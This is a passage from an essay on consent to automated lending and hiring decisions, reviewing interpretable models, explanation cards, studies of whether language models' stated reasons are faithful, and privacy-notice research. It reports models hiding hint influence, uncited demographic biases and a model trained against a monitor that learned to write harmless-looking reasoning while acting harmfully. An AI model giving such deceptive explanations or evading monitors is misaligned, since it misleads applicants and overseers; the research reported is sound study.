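Averages can hide large differences, however. *XNNTab* (2025) compared XGBoost with logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.78 and XGBoost 0.82 on one dataset, but on another they scored 0.36 and 0.97. A specially designed interpretable neural network reached 0.96 on the second dataset, so the simplest model can perform badly where another interpretable model does well. *Selecting Feature Interactions for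 Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that explainable boosting machines beat XGBoost at predicting quantities, although the best opaque models still did better than the interpretable ones. Simplicity can also take more computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models sparse took significantly longer to train.

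A model that researchers call interpretable may still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps in models like the explainable boosting machine are often so irregular that practitioners can't make sense of them. He replaces them with simple bell-shaped hills, and on six datasets his models came close to the accuracy of the originals. Günther and colleagues' results support his concern. If a model only adds up one curve for each fact about the applicant, SHAP correctly gives each curve's height at the applicant's value, measured from the curve's average. But if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, these heights are still uninformative, because nobody can infer the height at five months in a job from the height at four.

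Rudin's case is stronger if many different models, called a Rashomon set, fit the same data about equally well, since one of them may be simple. An applicant might also challenge a refusal by pointing to an equally good model that would have approved her. For a given rule, Bressan and colleagues consider all the decision trees that disagree with it about no more than a chosen share of people, and ask how deep the shallowest one is. COMPAS and the three rules show that a very simple model can match a complicated one. But sometimes the shallowest tree grows without limit as the required agreement gets closer, so a large set doesn't guarantee a readable model, and the lender has to look for one.

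If the lender looks for a simpler model and finds one, premise 4 may still be true of the 400 trees, but the lack of a simple explanation is then the lender's choice. Millum and Bromwich's objection to needlessly unreadable disclosures could also apply to that choice of model.

The choice is harder if the readable model is slightly worse. Suppose that out of 10,000 people who would repay, the readable model wrongly refuses 850 and the complex one refuses 800. With the readable model, all 10,000 could learn the main grounds of the decision before they consent, but 50 more of them would be refused loans. This may be a fair exchange for mortgages, but it probably isn't for small purchases on credit, where applicants have less need to know the grounds.

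All of these comparisons use tables of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. An employer whose software assesses video interviews or reads application letters can't assume that a simple model would do as well. Günther and colleagues' theorems don't cover such systems. Suzuki and Wang's inequality does, but it again doesn't rule out any explanation when a very large language model reads a letter and answers only "interview" or "reject". The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether such a decision has a simple explanation.

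### Reporting where an explanation holds

A lender that keeps its complex model can still say how far each explanation applies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding this information to the explanation. It starts with a 32-year-old woman whose bank tells her that she needs $10,000 more in her account. She plans to save it over two years, assuming that having more than the required amount won't hurt her and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people the same advice. With a complex model, all three assumptions can be false.

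Their sample card concerns an applicant in a German dataset old enough to use marks. It advises her to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it, and then adds:

- The advice holds for any larger amount of savings, as long as she does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- If her job or the number of people who depend on her changes, the advice may no longer hold.
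- The model refuses all similar applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, and the same advice applies to them.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative once the card gives either a region around the suggested change where the model approves everyone, or a region around the applicant where the same change works for everyone. If neither region exists, the counterfactual is uninformative. If the region is tiny, the card shows this, and the applicant knows not to rely on the advice.

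They also design a card for doctors who use SHAP. In one of their examples, a patient's predicted risk falls if only his age is raised. But the share for age rises with age among his 50 nearest neighbours in the data, so a doctor would probably conclude that the model predicts greater risk for older patients. The patient's predicted risk falls anyway because raising his age also changes the shares of his other facts. The card has two lines showing the largest and smallest effects that changing age has on the prediction for any patient in the group. If the lines are far apart, the doctor can see that the plot is a poor guide to what the model does.

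The sample card comes from a single decision tree, which is easy to search for such regions. With 400 trees, the lender would have to do more work and might find only small regions. Günther and colleagues have not yet run user studies to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

The cards explain past decisions, but the lender could print a statement like the last one on the sample card before anyone applies: "We refuse everyone under 26.5 who has no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings." This is an anchor without exceptions, so it is informative however complicated the rest of the model is. Readers can check whether it covers them without giving the lender any data. The lender must build the statement from facts the model uses, since Rudin warns that a rule can match a model's decisions while relying on different facts. People in the group then have an explanation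 that is faithful, simple and informative.

Suppose the lender finds ten such groups, some that it always approves and some that it always refuses, and together they contain 7,000 of its 10,000 applicants. Premise 4 is false for those 7,000 people, even though nobody can summarise the whole model. The other 3,000, who may include the woman who has just changed jobs, can see from the same list that none of the ten rules covers them, so they know before they tick the box that they don't know the grounds on which the software will decide.

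## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

If the lender replaced its 400 trees with a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, it could offer everyone an explanation, including the woman who has just changed jobs. The model would read her application, decide on it and explain the decision in a short paragraph. Before she ticked the box, she could ask it how it treats people in new jobs and get an answer she could understand. An employer could screen CVs in the same way. These explanations would be simple and seem informative, but they would disprove premise 4 only if they were also faithful, and a language model can write a convincing but unfaithful explanation of its decision.

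### Where the stated reasons come from

Developers train a language model to continue text. It produces a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and uses the result to produce the next one. If the lender asks for the decision first, the decision is already in the text when the model writes its reasons. The lender can instead ask for the reasons first. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, and it can help the model reach that answer, as working on paper helps a person with a long sum. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought, often in a separate section that the user never sees.

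When a language model gives reasons for a decision, those reasons are further output from the same network, and nothing guarantees that they match the calculations inside it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup table.

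Barez and colleagues think the design of language models makes gaps between a model's explanation and its actual process likely, because the model can follow several routes to an answer at once, while a written account usually describes only one. For example, a model may write "144 = 12 × 12" when finding the square root of 144, but still answer 12 if researchers delete that line.

The lender could keep its decision trees and use a language model only to put their results into words. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) checked one explanation of a borrower's credit risk that a language model wrote with the SHAP and LIME figures in its prompt. According to the explanation, the borrower's age, income and wish for a venture loan all increased the risk, but the figures showed that all three reduced it. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, which had increased the risk.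 One case can't show how often this happens. The lender could catch these mistakes by comparing the text with the figures, but if the language model makes the decision itself, there are no such figures to check against.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without tracing its calculations. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the stated reasons include that addition.

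In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested two early chatbot models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models example questions with the options reordered so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that the models then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

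In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested reasoning models with blunter hints, such as a line stating that the answer is C. *CRoS* (2026) sets out a careful way to score this kind of test. Researchers pick questions that the model gets right on its own, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and calculate:

score = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence / all switches to the hinted answer

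In Anthropic's study, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence about 25% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was about 39%.

These figures are low, but they were probably an improvement on models without such training. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), researchers put a black square beside the right answers to some easy questions, and then beside a possibly wrong answer to another question. When they switched to the marked answer, three reasoning models mentioned the square 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model.

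The loan applicant would probably see only the final answer, however, and not the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted separately how often each of them acknowledged a hint:

| Model | Chain of thought | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

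With the last three models, a lender could learn what had influenced a decision by reading the chain of thought, but the explanations given to applicants almost never mentioned it.

The results also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time in the black-square test, 39% in Anthropic's study and 95.5% here. An applicant therefore can't judge how far to trust a model's reasons from any single percentage.

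*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. But these tests count cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, so the omitted hint is usually what changed the answer.

### Decisions about people

Loan applications contain many facts that a lender shouldn't use. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts like these influenced seven language models from 2025 when they decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. For each attribute, such as gender or religion, another language model wrote two versions of an application that were supposed to differ only in that attribute. The researchers checked whether the decisions changed more often in one direction than in the other. They reported an attribute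 as a hidden influence only if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women for loans, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and three favoured applicants with better English.

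These average effects are small. Some may reflect other differences between the two versions, because the check for such differences was imperfect. Arcuschin and colleagues think the pattern is too consistent across models and tasks for such differences to explain all of it. Grok 4.1 Fast's output mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models' output did, sometimes only to describe them as irrelevant.

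*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives a hiring example in which Claude 4 Sonnet received the same CV for two candidates who differed only in name and pronoun. It accepted one and rejected the other, with plausible reasons each time. Neither candidate could have detected the problem from their own explanation, because the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two explanations.

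*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. Always putting the right answer in position B, which had misled models from 2023, had almost no effect.

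How information reaches a model also affects whether its chain of thought discloses the information's influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. It gave them clues about the user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue was in a document retrieved by a software tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The test was about pleasing users rather than assessing applicants, but a lender's system would also retrieve documents, such as bank statements and references.

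Models' explanations have become more faithful in some tests, but not reliably. Reasoning models mention hints more often than earlier models did, and some old tricks no longer work. But when Arcuschin and colleagues tested loan decisions, they found the same number of hidden influences in a reasoning model as in a similar model without reasoning training.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

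A model may use its chain of thought to work out the answer, or it may reach the answer first and then write reasons to fit. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first computation and the second rationalisation. Researchers try to tell them apart by editing the chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several such tests, including one that adds mistakes to the reasoning. If the answer stays the same after a mistake that should have changed it, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning.

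Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed this method further. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, for example by turning a 2 into a 7, and deleted everything after that step. The model then had to continue from the mistake. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the results were:

| Task | Correct before editing | Wrong after the planted mistake |
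|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model nearly always reached the right answer on easy problems despite a mistake in its written steps, but it often followed the mistake on hard ones, which suggests that it needed the steps there. Whether it followed the mistake depended far more on the difficulty of the task than on the kind of mistake.

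The test has limits. A model may recover because it noticed the planted mistake and corrected it, in which case its written reasoning did affect the answer. Even if the answer depends on what the model wrote, it may also depend on something the model left out. For example, a lender's model might use the debt calculation in its chain of thought while the applicant's name affects how it judges the result.

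A model can probably decide on a loan or a CV without writing anything first, as it can with easy tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, and much less with softer judgements such as those that need common sense. If hiring decisions are like these softer judgements, the reasons a model writes may often have little effect on its choice.

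METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the best evidence for trusting chains of thought. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it gave models maths questions that they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were obvious, and others were puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with puzzle clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Another language model, given the reasoning, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

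If a model plans something complicated, the plan will probably show in the text it writes, which should reassure people who worry about such plans. Job applicants have less reason to be reassured, because a model can take in a first name without writing about it. A first name is more like the obvious clues that models often failed to mention.

### Testing whether the reasons predict other decisions

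For consent, it matters more whether the stated reasons tell the applicant how the model treats people like her. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested something close to this. A model answered a question about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would answer about a similar person, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was:

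gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it achieves 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

Much of that information could have come from another model, however. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's explanation of its own decision apparently provides only a little information that another model's could not.

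Some explanations also misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

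The lender can check some explanations more directly by asking the model which change to an application would reverse its decision, then running the altered application through the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used this test and found that the share of suggested changes that reversed the decision rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. A lender could discard the suggestions that failed before any applicant saw them.

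Training the model until its reasons looked acceptable would be riskier. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Similarly, if a lender penalised every mention of religion, its model might stop mentioning religion while religion still influenced its decisions.

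### Consent based on a false explanation

Suppose the woman with the new job asks the lender's model how it will assess her. It replies that it looks mainly at income and debts, and that a recent job change won't count against her. She ticks the box because of this reply, but the model does mark down people in new jobs. She has the same kind of false belief as the woman who trusted the leaflet, and may hold it more firmly because the reply answered her own question.

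As with the leaflet, her consent fails on Taylor's account even if the lender believed the reply. For Millum and Bromwich, however, it matters whether the lender knew that the model's explanations of its own decisions are often wrong. An incomplete reply can also mislead her. If it is presented as a complete list of what counts but mentions only her finances, she may conclude that her religion plays no part and agree for that reason.

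The lender's employee could also give reasons that she made up afterwards. Barez and colleagues argue in reply that people can check human reasons in critical fields against other evidence, such as official documents, and that developers can inspect a model's calculations in a way nobody may inspect a person's thoughts. Developers' ability to inspect their models supports asking more of them, but it doesn't make the employee's reasons more accurate. If she tells the applicant that job changes don't matter to her when they do, consent based on that statement has the same defect as consent based on a model's inaccurate explanation.

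The lender could warn applicants that the model's explanation of its decision may be wrong. This would avoid misleading them, but they still wouldn't know the grounds for the decision, and it is odd to give someone an explanation and tell her not to rely on it. The lender could instead make the job start date more recent on 1,000 past applications, run them through the model again, and tell applicants how many decisions changed. If 140 approvals became denials and no denials became approvals, the lender could report that in one sentence. Applicants would learn that a new job can count against them, and the lender wouldn't need the model's explanation.

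## What people read and understand: privacy notices and model explanations

The lender can now tell applicants, in one true sentence, that a new job may count against them. The sentence helps only those who read and understand it. Most of the evidence on whether people do either comes from online privacy, which has long relied on notice and consent. Under this approach, an organisation publishes what it does with people's data and treats their agreement, or their silence, as permission.

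### How long the reading would take

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website she visited, once a year. The policies of 75 popular sites ran from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes ten minutes. From traffic data they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year:

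1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. The estimate ranges from 181 hours a year, assuming shorter policies and fewer sites, to 304, assuming longer policies and more sites. The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate, because McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate a yearly figure from weekly and monthly ones.

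Looking up particular points also takes time. McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six policies and five questions, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The median time to answer all five was between 18 and 26 minutes, depending on the policy.

A mortgage applicant deals with a few lenders, and spending half an hour on each lender's documents is reasonable for a decision that will affect her for decades. But a job hunter who applies to 100 employers, each with a ten-minute notice about its screening software, would need about 17 hours to read them all.

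### Experiments with a fictitious service

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% chose it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they should have taken at least 15 minutes. The terms said that NameDrop would share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

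*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a second experiment, with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. This time the privacy policy allowed NameDrop to pass data to companies that assess people's eligibility for jobs, bank loans, insurance and university places. Of the participants, 91.4% accepted the policy, most without opening it. The terms of service now required users to give up a kidney, and 83.4% accepted them. Only four people mentioned the kidney when asked about concerns.

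The figure of four probably understates how many people noticed the clause. Some may have taken it for a joke, and some of the 83 people who rejected the terms may have done so because of the clause without mentioning it. Participants also knew that they were taking a survey, which gave them less reason to be careful. But the reading times don't depend on what anyone chose to mention. Among those who opened the 7,727-word privacy policy, the median was 24 seconds, long enough to read about 100 words.

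People's reports of what they read are unreliable. Participants in the second experiment said they had spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined. A lender therefore learns little from a ticked box that says "I have read the notice". Dougherty would hold an applicant responsible for ignoring a half-page notice, but probably not for ignoring a text that takes half an hour to read.

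NameDrop's clause about eligibility also matters because, even if an applicant reads a mortgage lender's notice carefully, some of the facts in her file may come from services she took only seconds to join years earlier.

### How the design of a banner changes the answer

Since 2018 the GDPR has led many websites to ask visitors for permission through cookie banners. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to track what she does online. Because banners are short and common, researchers can vary their design and observe what real visitors do.

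Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One version listed several uses of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. Some visitors found the boxes empty and others found them already ticked. Utz and colleagues compared the results with about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other sites. Among visitors who accepted or declined everything, these shares accepted:

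| Boxes at the start | German shopping site | 2,000 sites using Cookiebot |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |
| Already ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |

The visitors saw the same information and had the same options, so pre-ticked boxes could hardly have made so much difference if people had been acting on a considered view about tracking. Many people apparently submit whatever is on the screen. In a survey after the experiment, 28 of 94 people thought that declining would keep them out of the website, and another 12 thought that the site would behave as if they had accepted. People with either belief would see little reason to decline, though fewer than 1% of the visitors who could have taken the survey did so.

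Most websites use consent notices that favour acceptance. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined banners on 680 popular British sites and set three minimum conditions: visitors must agree by a clear action, rejecting must be as easy as accepting, and no optional box may be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a survey of consent notices on 300 news sites, which found manipulative designs on 297 of them.

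Nouwens and colleagues also had 40 people in the United States browse normally for days or weeks while a browser extension inserted consent banners. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants allowed a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers, although consent is legally supposed to be specific.

A larger American experiment suggests that hiding an option affects people's choices much more than greying it out. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that 61% of people accepted all cookies in ordinary browsing when the banner displayed every option equally clearly. Putting "reject all" behind an extra click reduced rejections, but greying out the alternatives raised acceptance by less than 2%. Many people closed the banner, and 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that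 closing it rejected cookies, though most American sites treat it as acceptance.

That mistake defeats even the weak version of premise 1. A person who closes the banner thinking she is refusing has not consented under any account of consent, because she doesn't know she is giving permission. A lender that treated closing a window as agreement to automated assessment would have the same problem, however well it explained the model.

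The stakes in these studies were small, and people may well read more when they are applying for a mortgage. But the studies do show that a high acceptance rate is not evidence that people understood what they accepted. If 95% of loan applicants tick the box to accept an automated decision, the lender should test whether that rate changes when it moves the button for requesting a human assessor before it draws conclusions from the figure.

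### The transparency paradox

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that privacy notices face what she called the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every recipient, purpose and exception is too long for people to read or follow, but shortening it removes details that could change the reader's mind, such as which business partners receive the data and what they may do with it.

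The consent banners that Nouwens and colleagues studied illustrate the trade-off between detail and brevity. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. Where sites also described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, about 32 minutes of reading. "We share your data with 315 partners" takes two seconds to read, but a visitor can't tell from it whether her insurer is one of them.

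The lender faces a similar choice between a printout of 400 trees and a leaflet about "main factors". In both cases, people don't read the accurate text and may be misled by the simpler one. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum later described the paradox as a loss of fidelity in exchange for clarity, which makes it even more like the conflict between faithful and simple explanations.

But a privacy policy describes practices that people at the company chose and can state. If the lender sells purchase records to insurers, it can accurately summarize that in a few words. Someone can ask whether the lender gives her data to her employer, and the answer is yes or no. The lender can even simplify its practices until a short summary leaves nothing out, for instance by not sharing data with anyone.

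A question about how the model treats a new job may have no answer that is both accurate and simple, however well it is written. Extra time also helps more with a policy than with a model. With enough time, a reader could finish the policy's 7,985 words and find out whether her insurer was on the list, but she could read every tree in the model and still not know how her job affects the score.

A short policy usually leaves its reader unaware of something, while a short account of a complex model can give her a false belief, as the leaflet did. But a policy that mentions only "trusted partners" may also give people a false idea of who these are. The lender can also sometimes change what it has to describe, as the company did, by replacing the 400 trees with a readable model.

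### Too many choices, and choices that add up

Nissenbaum's argument applies even to a single notice. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, writing in 2013, was more concerned with what happens when people face a great many. He called the legal approach "privacy self-management", because it gives people information and choices and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits for themselves. He argued that this fails even for well-informed and rational people. (He has since proposed that the law give such consent only limited force.)

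One of his reasons is that a person could perhaps manage her data with a few companies, but not with hundreds. Participants in Farronato and colleagues' experiment visited 53 different sites a week and spent 7.34 seconds on a typical banner. If every site had a banner, that would come to six and a half minutes a week, worth about $4 at the average American wage. This cost is modest, but people have little time to think about each banner, since 7.34 seconds is enough to read about 30 words.

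Solove's other reason is that harm often comes from combining facts. Suppose a parking app records that a woman visits a hospital every Tuesday, and a shop records that she has started buying headscarves. She might reasonably allow either record on its own. A company that obtains both may guess that she has cancer. She couldn't have weighed that risk when she agreed to the app's terms, because the shop's record didn't exist yet.

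*Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found that after someone accepts tracking cookies on one website, her browser sends many of them to tracking companies when she visits other websites, even before she has answered the banners there. If she then rejects cookies on one of those sites, she may wrongly think she has prevented the tracking.

Much of Solove's objection does not apply to the loan applicant's choice between the software and the employee, because that choice concerns one lender and one application, and she learns the result within days. The objection is stronger against the many earlier permissions that put facts into her file, since each may have seemed too minor to think about.

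### What other people's data reveal

People who carefully refuse to share their information aren't fully protected either. Barocas and Nissenbaum argued in 2014 that when enough people disclose something, a company can infer it about those who did not. Their examples include the American retailer Target, which studied what women bought after telling it they were pregnant and looked for similar purchases to identify other pregnant customers.

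Here is how this could work at a bank. The lender asks 10,000 customers whether they are expecting a child. Only 2,000 answer, and 100 of them say yes. The lender then compares their card payments and finds that a certain combination of purchases is common among those who said yes:

| | Expecting | Not expecting |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the combination | 60 | 40 |
| Did not | 40 | 1,860 |

Another customer left the question blank because she thought it was none of the lender's business. Without her card payments, the lender's best estimate of the chance that she is expecting a baby would be 5%, the share among everyone who answered. But she bought the combination, and 60 of the 100 people who answered and had bought it were expecting a baby. If people who answered are similar to those who didn't, the chance that she is expecting is 60%. The lender may now predict that her income will fall.

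The inference does need some information about her. She could have prevented it by keeping her purchases private, but she gave the lender those records so that it could make her payments. She could not have known what they would reveal, and even the lender learned that only by comparing other people's answers.

In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the advertising industry's standard descriptions of what websites do with data. Their description of profiles says, "We might also use data from users who are similar to you." A notice can mention this practice in plain words, as here, without telling readers what a company will infer about them.

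The lender's scoring model also relies on other people's data. If the loan applicant agrees to let the lender keep her repayment record, that record will affect strangers' scores. Economists call such effects externalities. Farronato and colleagues leave them out of their calculations, so their estimates cover only the person making the choice.

This weakens consent to data collection more than consent to a decision. The customer gained little by leaving the question blank. But if the loan applicant refuses automated assessment, an employee decides instead, whatever the lender has learned from other people.

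### Whether explanations improve understanding

Researchers have tested model explanations on ordinary people less than they have tested privacy notices, and the results are mixed. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies. In one by Cheng and colleagues, people understood a student admissions model better when they could interact with the explanation or see the model's inner workings. Bove and colleagues later tested interactive explanations for car insurance and found the opposite effect. Bertrand and colleagues studied software that gives financial advice and found that SHAP explanations neither improved users' understanding nor helped them judge how far to trust it. Of these studies, the last is closest in subject to lending, and it suggests that sending applicants their SHAP shares might not help them even if the shares were faithful.

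Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained to 30 people a system that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. An employee would have confirmed or corrected each result, but the agency never put the system into regular use. Participants received the explanation as a flowchart with written comments, a conversation or an interactive version. Afterwards they could discuss whether the system was fair, though some gave much more detailed arguments than others. Because everyone received an explanation, the study can't show how much they would have understood without one.

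The Austrian system's designers could list what it counted: age, gender, citizenship, education, impairments, occupation, earlier jobs and the local job market. It also counted obligations to care for others, but only for women. A job-seeker can quickly understand this, and may object to it strongly, without knowing how the system calculates its results.

The same explanation can also raise some people's opinion of a system and lower others'. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a tool that estimated how positive people felt from what they wrote about an experience. The tool gave each of 600 words a weight and added up the weights. One version showed only the overall result on a meter, while another also coloured each word according to its weight. The colours showed users almost everything the model did, which made this explanation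 about as faithful and simple as an explanation can be. Seeing them made some users think the tool was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. The colours tended to reassure people who were puzzled by the tool, but people who already thought they understood it began to notice its flaws.

People may have been right to lose confidence, because the tool's estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A lender that judged explanations by how many applicants then agreed to automated assessment would discard an explanation that had rightly made applicants less confident.

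### Explanations with nothing in them

People sometimes accept a reason that gives them no information. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if told the person had to make copies. With twenty pages, 24% agreed if given no reason or told the person had to make copies, and 42% agreed if told the person was in a rush.

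In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar study with a program that recommended meals. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones, though only 30 people took part. Springer and Whittaker describe related findings that people rated random outputs as moderately accurate, and that users were more satisfied with their news feeds when given placebo controls, which had no real effect.

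If the photocopier result carries over to lending, applicants would be most likely to accept an empty explanation when little is at stake, as with credit for a washing machine. Someone applying for a mortgage might examine the lender's explanation more closely. Neither experiment tested loans, and a loan applicant would also find the explanation harder to judge. Anyone can see that "because I have to make copies" is no reason to jump the queue, but few people could tell whether a list of "main factors" reflects how the model made its decision.

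An applicant's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that she understands it. A better test is to ask her to predict, for example, whether someone with her income who had just changed jobs would be more or less likely to get the loan, and then compare her answer with the model's output.

### What affected people ask

Schmude and colleagues (2024) let 24 people ask the questions, whereas researchers usually decide in advance what to explain. The participants came from a job agency and an apartment complex mostly for retirees. Each heard about either a system that predicts employment or a health wristband for older people, and had two 15-minute periods to question a researcher before deciding whether the system should be used.

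They asked about the data, the system's specifications, how people would use it, and the setting it would operate in. Those who saw high risks wanted to know why anyone intended to introduce the system, while those who saw low risks were more interested in how it worked. An organisation can explain its intentions however complicated its model is. The lender could say, for example, that it uses software because it is cheaper, and that it refuses applicants below 70% because it loses money on them.

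After receiving the answers, participants felt more confident in their decisions, but their understanding still had gaps. Some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how much they had understood, and some tried to have someone else understand it for them. This complicates consent, because an applicant who overestimates what she knows has less reason to ask for the employee.

The study was small, and its participants were choosing for others as well as themselves, which may have made them more interested in intentions. They also had half an hour with an expert, which a lender is unlikely to offer someone buying a washing machine. Even so, their questions suggest that people who fear a system want to know what it is for before they learn how it calculates, which supports the distinction between the grounds of a decision and its full mechanism.

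### How much better design can do

Defenders of notice and consent can argue that bad notices cause most of these failures. Several changes to notices help, though researchers have often measured attention or readability instead of understanding.

Plain wording makes notices much easier to read. Bećirović and colleagues rewrote the industry's description of advertising profiles, lowering its reading level from third-year college to seventh grade, according to one standard formula. The formula counts features such as long words and sentences, and the researchers did not test the new text on readers. They also found that plain language can't supply details a banner leaves out. Their descriptions of all eleven standard purposes total nearly 900 words and take about three and a half minutes to read, whereas visitors to Utz and colleagues' site took a median of seven or eight seconds to answer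 the more detailed banners.

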